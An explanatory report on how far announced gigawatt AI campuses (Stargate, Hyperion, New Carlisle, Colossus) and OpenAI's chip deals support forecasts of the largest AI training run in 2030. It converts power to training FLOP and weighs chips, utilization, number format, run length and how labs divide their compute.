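# How far to trust announced gigawatt campuses and chip deals when forecasting AI training compute in 2030

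## What was announced, and what does a gigawatt in an announcement measure?

AI companies train and run their models in data centers, which are buildings full of specialised chips and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. During 2025 several of these companies announced campuses (sites with one or more data center buildings close together) much larger than any then running, and most of them gave the size as an amount of electrical power. OpenAI put its building programme, Stargate, at 10 gigawatts. Meta named two campuses, Prometheus and Hyperion. Amazon was building a campus in Indiana for Anthropic, and xAI was planning one near Memphis, Tennessee. OpenAI also made deals with the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom for six to ten gigawatts each.

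Forecasters have used announced gigawatt figures to estimate how large the biggest AI training run could be in 2030. Those estimates depend on what the figures measure, which companies rarely specify.

A gigawatt is a billion watts. The US Department of Energy equates that with the capacity of an average American nuclear plant, according to Newsio's *Elon Musk says AI could run into power capacity issues* (2025), a repost of a CNBC report. ETCentric's *Meta Power Play Includes Data Centers of Up to 5 Gigawatts* defines gigawatt capacity as a maximum load, so a one-gigawatt campus can draw that much at any moment but may average less.

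### Operations, chips and watts

The forecasters want to estimate the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, the computation that produces one AI model. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and the size of a run is the total FLOP it uses. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second. The size of a run is therefore the FLOP/s its hardware achieves multiplied by how many seconds it lasts. An announcement in gigawatts includes neither the hardware's speed nor the run's length.

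Chips differ a good deal in speed, so chip counts are hard to compare across companies. The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. In *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), the research group Epoch AI converts between chips by the maximum number of operations each can perform per second in 8-bit, a coarse number format that chips handle quickly. Its figures put one H100 at just under 2 × 10^15 such operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2 chip is slower by this measure, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* equates nearly 500,000 of them with about 300,000 H100e.

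IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware alone, while facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power, so a site with a PUE of 1.3 needs 1.3 gigawatts to run one gigawatt of hardware. For the big AI campuses, PUE is roughly 1.2 to 1.4 at peak, when the weather is hot and cooling uses the most power.

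### Why companies count in gigawatts

Meta (2025) describes how power came to set the size of a cluster, a group of chips that work together on one job. In 2023, Meta's engineers designed a cluster to use all the electricity available in one data center building, then typically in the low tens of megawatts (a megawatt is a thousandth of a gigawatt). They built two of these clusters, each with 24,000 H100s. When Meta's researchers wanted more, the engineers emptied five working data centers to make room for a single cluster of 129,000 H100s. Prometheus, the next cluster, had to spread over several ordinary buildings, some weatherproof tents and rented space nearby, because even a whole group of Meta's existing buildings drew only a small fraction of a gigawatt.

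By 2025 electricity was also becoming hard to get. That May, Musk told CNBC that AI could run short of power generation by mid-2026, and he listed chips and transformers as the other limits. Before Amazon's Indiana campus, the local utility expected peak demand of about 2.8 gigawatts across its Indiana territory. Weise and Metz report in *At Amazon's biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI* that it now expects more than 7 gigawatts by about 2030, with the campus making up around half of the increase.

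Companies also have a practical reason to state deals in gigawatts. A deal that runs to 2029 covers chips that nobody can buy yet, and a buyer who doesn't know how many chips there will be can still say how much power they will draw. In September 2025, Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025), said of the AI race that "the unit of measure is gigawatts going live". By then, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was writing about a factory that would produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week.

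Not all announcements are made in gigawatts. Amazon first announced Project Rainier, which includes the Indiana campus, in chips and computing speed. In *AWS Trainium2 Instances Now Generally Available* (2024), it promised hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips and more than five times the exaflops (a measure of FLOP/s) that Anthropic had used for its models of the time. Musk usually counts chips. In a July 2025 post, reproduced in LatestLY's *Elon Musk Says xAI's Colossus 1 Supercluster With 230k GPUs*, he described the first batch at Colossus 2, xAI's new site, as 550,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips. He also gave xAI a goal of 50 million H100-equivalents within five years. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that all AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 came to about 20 million.

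### The announcements and their terms

These are the main announcements of 2025 as first worded, with changes made to the wording later that year. Announced capacity is the power a company says a project will reach, whether or not construction has begun.

| Date | Project and parties | Gigawatts | First promised date | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 (project unveiled December 2024) | Hyperion, Louisiana: Meta | "2GW+"; "up to 5" from July 2025 | 2 GW by 2030; none for 5 GW | Meta's own project; joint venture with Blue Owl funds from October 2025 |
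| 21 January 2025 | Stargate: OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle, MGX | None in the text; 10 in OpenAI's accounts from July | Four years, for the $500 billion | New company stating an intention to invest |
| 20 May 2025 | Colossus 2, near Memphis: xAI | About 1 | November 2025 to February 2026 | Statement by Musk in an interview |
| Mid-2025 (state announcement April 2024) | New Carlisle, Indiana, part of Project Rainier: Amazon, for Anthropic | 2.2, as reported by the *New York Times* | None | Amazon's own campus, with a state tax deal |
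| July 2025 | Prometheus, Ohio: Meta | 1 | 2026 | Meta's own project |
| 22 July 2025 | OpenAI and Oracle | 4.5; "up to 4.5" from September | None for the full amount | Agreement |
| 22 September 2025 | OpenAI and Nvidia | At least 10 | First GW in second half of 2026 | Letter of intent |
| 23 September 2025 | Stargate sites: OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank | Nearly 7 planned in total | Up to 1.5 GW within 18 months | List of selected sites, one expansion still "potential" |
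| 6 October 2025 | OpenAI and AMD | 6 | First GW from second half of 2026 | Definitive agreement |
| 13 October 2025 | OpenAI and Broadcom | 10 | Start in second half of 2026, end by 2029 | Term sheet |

The rows belong to four different kinds of announcement: a programme total, a named campus, a cloud contract and a chip supply deal.

Stargate's 10 gigawatts is a programme total, meaning the capacity a company intends to reach across all its sites, including any it has not yet chosen. Stargate was first announced as a sum of money. In *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), OpenAI and SoftBank wrote that a new company "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately, and that they were still finalising definitive agreements. They gave no gigawatt figure. Six months later, in *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025), OpenAI described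 the January commitment as $500 billion "into 10 gigawatts", so dating the 10 gigawatts to January relies on this later description.

The September total was better supported, because OpenAI could by then name sites. OpenAI (2025) listed five new ones. Oracle was to develop three, in Shackelford County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; and a Midwestern location that turned out to be in Wisconsin. SoftBank was to develop the other two, in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas. OpenAI put planned capacity at nearly 7 gigawatts, including the flagship site at Abilene, Texas, and some projects with the cloud company CoreWeave. That total is hard to reconcile with the figures for its parts. OpenAI wrote that the three Oracle sites and a possible 600-megawatt expansion near Abilene "can deliver" over 5.5 gigawatts, and that the two SoftBank sites "can scale to" 1.5. Those add up to more than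 7 before counting the flagship site or CoreWeave. The 5.5 may include the original Abilene site, or OpenAI may count what a site can deliver more generously than what it has planned; the announcement leaves this unclear. Constellation Research attributed all 5.5 gigawatts to Abilene the same day, which is a good reason to check the companies' own wording.

A named campus is easier to check, since it has land, permits and a power supply that outsiders can look for. But when a company builds for itself, no customer holds it to the announced figure, and it can revise the figure up or down. Meta's plans for its Hyperion site in Louisiana changed within a year. Meta unveiled the site in December 2024 as a $10 billion project. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a "2GW+" data center (Data Center Dynamics, *Meta plans $60-65bn capex on AI data center boom*). In July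 he wrote that it would be able to scale up to 5 gigawatts "over several years" (ITPro, *Meta working on a 5GW data center to supercharge AI infrastructure*), while ETCentric gave the plan as 2 gigawatts by 2030 with growth from there. In September Meta added that Hyperion would start to come online in 2028. The October financing, a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl, had a target of up to $27 billion in total development costs, according to Goldman (2026), in *Meta's Hyperion AI data center will sprawl*. A forecast that lists Hyperion at 5 gigawatts in 2030 therefore combines Zuckerberg's July figure with a date given for 2 gigawatts.

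New Carlisle grew in a similar way. The Indiana Economic Development Corporation (2024) announced it as an $11 billion investment. Weise and Metz report that the tax deal behind that sum covered 16 buildings, and that Amazon now plans about 30, which would draw 2.2 gigawatts in total. Amazon's own statements about Rainier give the number of chips instead. Amazon also describes Rainier as spread across multiple data centers in the United States, so it includes more than the New Carlisle campus. Amazon's plan to add 2.4 gigawatts at new sites in northern Indiana is separate from the campus.

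In a cloud contract, a customer agrees to rent computing capacity that somebody else builds and owns. OpenAI signed one with Oracle in July for 4.5 gigawatts. By September the figure had become "up to 4.5", and OpenAI valued the partnership at more than $300 billion over five years. Anthropic later signed one with Amazon, committing to spend more than $100 billion over ten years and securing up to 5 gigawatts. Such contracts commit money to the capacity, but "up to" makes the figure a maximum, and the capacity may be spread across several campuses.

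The largest announcements are chip supply deals, which are agreements to deploy a stated number of gigawatts of one vendor's chips, usually without naming sites. OpenAI's three deals total 26 gigawatts, though some of those chips may be meant for buildings already counted in other announcements. The deals also differ in how firm they are. OpenAI and Nvidia signed a letter of intent, which records what the parties hope to agree, and said they would settle the details in the coming weeks (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI and Broadcom had a term sheet, an outline of the main terms that normally comes before a full contract (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI described only the AMD deal as a definitive agreement (OpenAI, 2025).

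The gigawatts in OpenAI's deals with AMD and Nvidia are also conditional. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, which takes effect in stages, the first with the first gigawatt and the rest as purchases approach six. The warrant is also subject to targets for AMD's share price and OpenAI's own progress. Nvidia intended to invest its "up to $100 billion" in OpenAI as each gigawatt was deployed. Both arrangements give OpenAI a reason to build but don't guarantee that it will. AMD (2025) listed the six gigawatts and their timing among its forward-looking statements, the legal category for expectations that may not come true, and NVIDIA (2025) warned investors that such statements "are not guarantees of future performance".

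### IT power or facility power?

Two companies can announce the same number of gigawatts and mean different amounts of hardware, because one may count only IT power and the other the power for the whole facility. For example, Vantage, the developer of the Stargate site in Shackelford County, gives its capacity as 1.4 gigawatts of IT power across ten buildings, while Epoch AI puts the same site at about 2 gigawatts of facility power. Epoch AI raised the figure to account for hot Texas summers and the site's closed-loop cooling, which saves water by not evaporating it but uses more energy than evaporative cooling. The implied ratio of facility power to IT power, known as PUE, is a little over 1.4.

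Confusing facility power with IT power leads to large errors. Reading the 2 gigawatts as IT power credits the site with over 40 percent more hardware than Vantage plans. If a forecaster instead takes the 1.4 gigawatts as facility power and divides by a PUE of 1.4, the result is one gigawatt of hardware, almost a third less than planned. Epoch AI warns that the Stargate companies have not been consistent about which of the two they report, so a forecast could overestimate one site and underestimate the next.

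At New Carlisle the gap looks smaller. Epoch AI projects 1.925 gigawatts of IT power for the finished campus, compared with the 2.2 gigawatts that Weise and Metz report. The higher figure is probably facility power, because it matches the campus's share of the load growth that the utility reported to regulators. If so, the ratio of facility power to IT power is about 1.14, which is plausible for a campus that cools its chips mostly with outside air. This check is rough because the two figures date from different years and may assume different numbers of buildings.

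The chip deals have no site to check against, and none of the three announcements defines its gigawatt. The OpenAI and Nvidia announcement refers both to "10 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems" and to 10 gigawatts of data centers with Nvidia systems in them. At a PUE of 1.4, 10 gigawatts of data centers hold about 7 gigawatts of hardware, while 10 gigawatts of hardware need 14 gigawatts of data centers. The AMD deal is for "6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs", which taken literally would exclude even the networking equipment and CPUs installed beside the GPUs.

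### From power to one training run

All of these figures measure promised power. A forecast of training compute estimates the FLOP used in a single run, and converting power to FLOP requires assumptions about chips and running time that the announcements do not supply. Epoch AI's estimate for Shackelford changed with its assumption about chips, even though the IT power stayed at 1.4 gigawatts. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected the site to hold 4.2 million H100-equivalents, based on a general trend in the energy efficiency of chips. By July, its *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* put the estimate at 3.6 million, based on specific Nvidia chips.

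A company also doesn't have to use a whole campus for one training run. Tom Brown, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its work with Amazon on chips and data centers, told Weise and Metz that at the Indiana site, "If you want to do one big run, you can do it." But Prasad Kalyanaraman, an Amazon vice president, said that keeping so much infrastructure for training alone would be inefficient, and that Amazon expected to use the same clusters for several purposes.

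## How does a gigawatt become training FLOP?

A site's IT power limits how many chips it can run, and the chips limit how many operations it can perform each second. A training run reaches only part of that speed, and only for as long as it lasts. The conversion is a single multiplication:

training FLOP = IT power ÷ watts per H100e × peak FLOP/s per H100e × utilization × seconds × share of the site used

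Watts per H100e is the IT power a site needs for each H100-equivalent, including the chip and its portion of the memory, CPUs and networking. Peak FLOP/s per H100e is fixed at 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. Utilization is the fraction of that peak that the run achieves. This section keeps the share at 1, as if one run used the whole campus.

The Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, is a good first example because it is now running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts it at 824 megawatts of IT power and 1.019 million H100e in November 2026, or about 810 watts per H100e. At about 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second per H100e, the campus's peak is 2.02 × 10^21 operations per second. A training run at 40 percent utilization would achieve 8.1 × 10^20 operations per second. Over 120 days, or about 10.4 million seconds, it would total about 8 × 10^27 FLOP.

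If the developer trains in 16-bit instead, the total is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, because Abilene's chips handle 16-bit numbers at half the speed and so complete half as many operations in 120 days. The two totals are directly comparable, since training a given model on a given amount of text takes the same number of operations in either format.

The 40 percent and the 120 days are round assumptions. The power and chip figures are estimates too, although better ones.

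### How Epoch AI estimates power

Companies rarely publish the IT power of a running site. Epoch AI pieces it together from cooling equipment, chip counts and permits.

Almost all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building is a clue to how much hardware is inside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers count the cooling units in satellite images and estimate each unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, using specifications for hundreds of products. They divide the total by an overhead factor because lighting and power supplies also give off heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow stated in a permit implied almost exactly the same capacity.

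This method depends on recognising the cooling equipment. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated the building's power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for its size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, and the model doesn't cover them.

Chip counts are more reliable but harder to get. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip, then by 1.14 to include other IT equipment. For xAI's Colossus 2, it was able to use a SpaceX securities filing, which lists a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors with "approximately 210 megawatts of compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes "compute power" to mean the servers alone, which gives 239 megawatts of IT power for that cluster. The same reading gives 946 megawatts for the whole site in the summer of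 2026, while the cooling equipment suggested about 850. If SpaceX meant all the IT equipment, the site total would be about 830 megawatts, so two readings of the company's own figure can differ by 14 percent.

Permits are most useful for estimating the power capacity of buildings that can't be photographed yet. Data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. Companies often install enough to power the whole site at peak demand, but the largest AI campuses increasingly have less backup than that, so Epoch AI checks the generator figures against other evidence.

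Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For a site listed at 1,000 megawatts, that means a range of roughly 700 to 1,400 megawatts. Where its researchers had reference values for comparison, the cooling model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of those values. They had tuned the model partly on the same references, so it may be less accurate for a new site.

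Abilene's power figures are better supported than those of most campuses. Six sources give between 139 and 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. For IT power, the developer Crusoe reported 103 megawatts per building, and in September 2026 an Oracle executive gave 618 megawatts for six of the eight buildings, which is also 103 each.

Planned sites are much less certain, because both the plan and the estimate can change. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projected that Meta's Hyperion campus would be finished in 2028 with 1,632 megawatts of IT power. Three weeks later, the projection was 2,064 megawatts at the end of 2029. The later projection relies on the utility Entergy's schedule for gas power plants near the campus.

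### Newer chips need fewer watts

Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* puts the finished campus at 5.24 million H100e, or 1.04 × 10^22 8-bit operations per second. At the same 40 percent utilization as before, a 120-day training run there would total about 4 × 10^28 FLOP. If the run started when the campus was complete, it would end around the end of April 2030.

That is about five times the Abilene result, from two and a half times the power. Hyperion would need about 390 watts per H100e, against Abilene's 810, so its newer chips account for the remaining factor of about 2.1.

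The table shows how much this number varies. The power and H100e figures for operating sites other than Abilene and Colossus 2 are from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its database. The last row uses NVIDIA's specifications for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell.

| Site | Chips | IT power (MW) | H100e (thousands) | Watts per H100e |
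|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 | 81 | 2,100 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 | 818 | 1,270 |
| Colossus 2, summer 2026 | Nvidia B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | 946 | 1,112 | 850 |
| Abilene | Nvidia B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | 824 | 1,019 | 810 |
| Lake Mariner | Google TPU v7 | 210 | 293 | 720 |
| Hyperion, end of 2029 | Not specified | 2,064 | 5,240 | 390 |
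| Nvidia's example site | Nvidia Rubin | 100 | 354 | 280 |

Nvidia doesn't say whether its 100 megawatts is IT power or facility power. If it is facility power, Rubin needs less than 280 watts.

New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but about a fifth less computing capacity, so ranking them by gigawatts gives the wrong order for training. A mistake about the chips can also matter more than a mistake about the power. In November 2026, Epoch AI revised which chips it thought were in Huawei's Wuhu data center, and its estimate of the site's computing capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its power estimate changed by only 2 megawatts.

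Epoch AI doesn't know which chips most sites use, so it infers them from what the owner was buying, assuming that chips go into service one quarter after the sale. For a campus due in 2029 there are no purchases to look at yet, so the forecaster has to rely on the trend in chip efficiency. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading chips had doubled about every two years.

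On that trend, a late campus loses less compute than its delay suggests. If a site with one gigawatt of IT power slips from the end of 2027 to the end of 2028, it contributes nothing in the meantime, but it could open with 1.4 times as many H100e as it would have had on schedule. A one-year slip might even raise a forecast of the largest training run in 2030. This applies only if the owner buys its chips late. A company that has already taken delivery will probably install the chips it has, so its site would open late with no extra compute. Epoch AI's projection for a data center at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, fell from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e in October 2026, when a revision replaced many of the expected Rubin chips with older B300s.

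Training runs may also speed up by less than the increase in a chip's peak speed. Rubin's 8-bit peak is about 3.5 times that of the GB200, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. But in the November 2026 round of MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark that times standard training jobs, NVIDIA (2026) reported a speed-up of "up to 2x" over Blackwell Ultra, the B300 generation, which Epoch AI credits with the same 8-bit peak as the B200. If Hyperion's chips also trained only twice as fast despite a peak 3.5 times higher, their utilization would be about 23 percent, compared with 40 percent for Blackwell, and the run would come to about 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP. Software for a new chip tends to improve after launch, so these estimates are probably too low for 2030. Still, H100e measures peak speed, so a forecaster who assumes the same utilization for every generation will overestimate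 the training compute of the newest chips.

### Which number format?

Epoch AI measures sites' computing power at 8-bit precision because, as far as it knows, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers. The labs publish little that would confirm this. At least one company with recent chips did otherwise. Reflection, an AI company, trained its Beam model mainly in 16-bit on Nvidia GB300s, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

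Even on chips whose peak speed doubles in 8-bit, switching to it speeds up a run by less than that, because some steps stay in a more precise format and others spend their time moving data instead of calculating. *LLMQ* (2025), which tested low-precision training on consumer graphics cards, found a gain of about 50 percent for sufficiently large models. If data center chips behave similarly, a run that reaches 40 percent of the 16-bit peak would reach about 30 percent of the 8-bit peak after the switch. At Abilene, that would give about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, between the two results above.

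Halving the 8-bit result to get a 16-bit one also works only for current chips. Nvidia lists Rubin at 17.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit but just 4 × 10^15 in 16-bit, less than a quarter. A 16-bit run at a Hyperion full of Rubin-like chips would therefore total about 1 × 10^28 FLOP, rather than the 2 × 10^28 that halving would suggest.

Training may move to even lower-precision formats. Rubin's peak for training in 4-bit is twice its 8-bit peak, and researchers are already pretraining smaller models in 4-bit. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) calculates utilization by dividing the speed of its 4-bit runs by the chip's 16-bit peak, which can give a result above 100 percent. Multiplying such a figure by an 8-bit peak would greatly overstate the run's compute, so utilization has to be measured against the same peak as the H100e count.

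### How much of the peak does a run achieve?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends aiming for more than 40 percent utilization in training. It explains that this is hard to reach in large runs because, when a model is spread over more chips, the chips spend more time exchanging results, and some sit idle at the start and end of each batch while they wait for others.

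Recent measurements are lower. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a job that trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 256 GB200s. Its utilization was 26 percent by the usual count and 33 percent after adding the operations that the chips repeated to save memory. The lower figure is the right one for estimating the size of a run, since repeating a calculation doesn't make the model larger or train it on more data.

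Beam is a more useful case because Reflection published enough to check the whole calculation. Reflection pretrained the model on 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days. Utilization was 21 percent of the 16-bit peak in steady running, and 18 percent including the slow period after each restart. The run recovered from interruptions 103 times, typically losing about an hour per restart. Only 77 percent of the elapsed time went into training steps that were kept in the final model.

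The model has 23.4 billion active parameters (the ones it uses for each piece of text) and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, the pieces into which software divides text. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At their 16-bit peak, the chips could have done nearly eight times as much in 21.9 days, so utilization over the whole run was about 13 percent. At that utilization, 120 days of 16-bit training at Abilene would give 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, about a sixth of the first estimate.

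Beam is probably a low case. It was Reflection's first open-weight model, and its design requires a lot of communication between chips because it has 256 "experts", sub-networks of which only some work on any one token. Reflection also improved during the run. After a set of fixes, 92 percent of the time in the last fifth of the run was productive. A lab with more experience may do much better. But 40 percent of the 8-bit peak, averaged over four months with every failure included, is a generous assumption, and no result in this evidence is close to it.

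The number of chips a data center can run depends on its IT power capacity. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance, but a utilization figure for the whole training run already includes the time chips sat idle. A forecaster who applies that figure and also reduces IT power to average consumption counts the same lost time twice.

### How long does a run last?

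Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Chips and training methods keep improving, so beyond some length a developer gets a better model by starting later with better tools than by starting now and running longer. Epoch AI's central estimate for that limit was 8.6 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 6.1 to 14.2. On the trend at the time, frontier runs would reach that limit around May 2027.

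An 8.6-month run at Abilene would use about 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP, just over twice the 120-day total. But longer runs can't remain a source of growth for long. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to them, so a forecast that extends the historical growth rate to 2030 assumes that more chips will make up for the lost growth.

As more of a training run goes into reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, a utilization figure from pretraining applies to less of the run. Beam's pretraining took three weeks, and a middle stage that taught the model to handle long texts took about four days. Reinforcement learning then took about four weeks on roughly 10,500 chips, of which around four in five generated attempts while the rest updated the model.

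### Which inputs matter most?

The table ranks the inputs by how far each one alone can move the result, using the ranges given above. The row for watts per H100e leaves out Huawei's chips because the 2025 announcements don't involve them. Including the Huawei Horinger site, at 2,100 watts per H100e, would widen that range to a factor of about 7.5 and put it first. Utilization and number format share a row because together they determine the speed of a run.

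| Input | Low result | High result | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization and number format | 13% of the 16-bit peak | 40% of the 8-bit peak | About 6 |
| Run length | About 8 weeks | 8.6 months | About 5 |
| Watts per H100e | 1,270 (Trainium) | 280 (Rubin) | About 4.5 |
| IT power of an operating site | Estimate ÷ 1.4 | Estimate × 1.4 | About 2 |

Which inputs are most uncertain depends on the site. Abilene's chips are mostly settled, so watts per H100e adds little uncertainty to its estimate, but for a campus due in 2029 the chips may be the biggest unknown. The ranges for run length and utilization both start from Beam, which is far smaller than the largest runs, and a lab that had paid for a gigawatt campus would probably run for longer and try harder to keep the chips busy. Even so, power, the input that companies announce, has the narrowest range.

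Actual runs have been much smaller than the formula allows. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the same thread that the largest models could have used more, because Kaplan wrote only "most".

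New Carlisle, the campus Amazon built for Anthropic, already had about 300,000 H100e in September 2025. At 40 percent utilization for 120 days, it would have delivered 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, 25 times Kaplan's figure. Even an eight-week run at Beam's low efficiency would have delivered nearly 2 × 10^26 FLOP. So Anthropic probably trained most of its models with only part of the computing capacity it had.

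## How much of the capacity can one training run use?

A training run that used a whole campus for 120 days would be close to the largest the site could do in that time. But companies also need chips to serve users and run experiments. They often train several models at once, their chips are spread across several sites, and some rent capacity to competitors.

### Who uses the Colossus campuses?

xAI built two large campuses in the Memphis area, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The company is now part of SpaceX, under the name SpaceXAI, and in 2026 it began renting much of this capacity to others. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). For Colossus 2, Epoch AI lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, as users.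 Google rents capacity from SpaceX too, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes.

By the summer of 2026 the two campuses held about 1.4 million H100e. Crediting all of it to xAI would have overcounted its compute by the 300,000 H100e that Anthropic had rented and an unknown part of the 1.1 million at Colossus 2. The whole of Colossus 2 could deliver about 9 × 10^27 FLOP in 120 days at 40 percent utilization. If, for illustration, its three users had equal shares, each could do a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. SpaceXAI may divide its share further, since Musk has said it is training models of 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters there.

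Who owns a campus matters little when forecasting the largest run by any company. Anthropic could use all of Colossus 1 for one run, just as xAI could have. Less capacity is available for a single run when several companies share a site, as at Colossus 2, but this may be temporary. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will have 1.8 million H100e in early 2027, so SpaceXAI could rent out a third of the campus and still have more than the entire site had in the summer of 2026.

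### How much compute does a lab have?

OpenAI has chip supply deals for 26 gigawatts, but it had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this was 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the time.

The estimate starts from OpenAI's own figures for its capacity: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted the 1.9 gigawatts to about 1.7 million H100e, using the specifications of Nvidia's main AI chips and servers and some assumptions about which generations OpenAI was renting. To estimate the world total, it started with the roughly 20 million H100e that chip companies had sold by then and subtracted those not yet installed. If the lag between sale and installation was one quarter, about 16 million were running and OpenAI had just under 11 percent of them. If it was two quarters, the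 total was 12 million and OpenAI's share was 14 percent.

Epoch AI checked the estimate against OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16 billion, using plausible hourly prices for chips, and got a broadly similar result. The estimate leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Those might add about 25 percent, but OpenAI doesn't control them and presumably couldn't use them for training.

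In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates for five labs, covering all the compute that each used for research, training and serving users.

| Lab | H100e, December 2025 (median) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
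| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

Google and Meta own far more compute than their AI labs use. Epoch AI estimates that Google has about 5 million H100e of chips, a quarter of the world total, but Google says around half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business. DeepMind shares the other half with Google's internal services. At Meta, outside analysts estimated in mid-2025 that about half of the compute went to recommender systems, which choose the posts and ads to show people. Meta has since given frontier AI a higher priority, but a forecaster still can't assume that every gigawatt Meta builds is available for training language models.

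Labs also differ in how much of their compute is in one place. Amazon's New Carlisle campus held about 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025, or roughly 40 percent of Anthropic's total. SpaceXAI had about 90 percent of its compute at the two Colossus campuses.

The leading labs may have a much larger share of the world's compute by 2030. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world total about tripled in 2025. Epoch AI works through a deliberately simple case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their share reaches 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the world's total supply of chips. A forecaster who starts from chip production in 2030 has to choose a share for the leading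 lab, and the 2025 share is probably too low.

### Research, final training runs and users

A lab splits its compute between inference, which means running finished models for users, and research and development (R&D). Some of the R&D compute goes to final training runs, which produce the models the lab releases. The rest goes to running experiments, generating synthetic training data and training models the lab never releases.

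OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI. In 2024 the R&D share was higher. Press reports said OpenAI spent $3 billion that year on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference, plus $1 billion on research compute whose cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs.

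One company in one year could be an exception, so Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the analysis for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public. They took the estimated FLOP of each released model, converted it to chip-hours using an assumed utilization, and multiplied by an assumed price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. They compared the total with each company's R&D compute spending over a 12-month period ending a quarter earlier, because a lab pays for a model's compute some months before releasing it.

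Final training runs accounted for 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 9.6 percent at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one poorly documented video model, and it falls to about 12 percent without that model's family. The shares are notably close given that MiniMax and Z.ai spent only $141 million and $216 million on R&D compute, far less than OpenAI.

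Denain and Wu warn that they measured spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. But spending is the better measure for estimating how many chips a run can have, because it tracks chip-hours.

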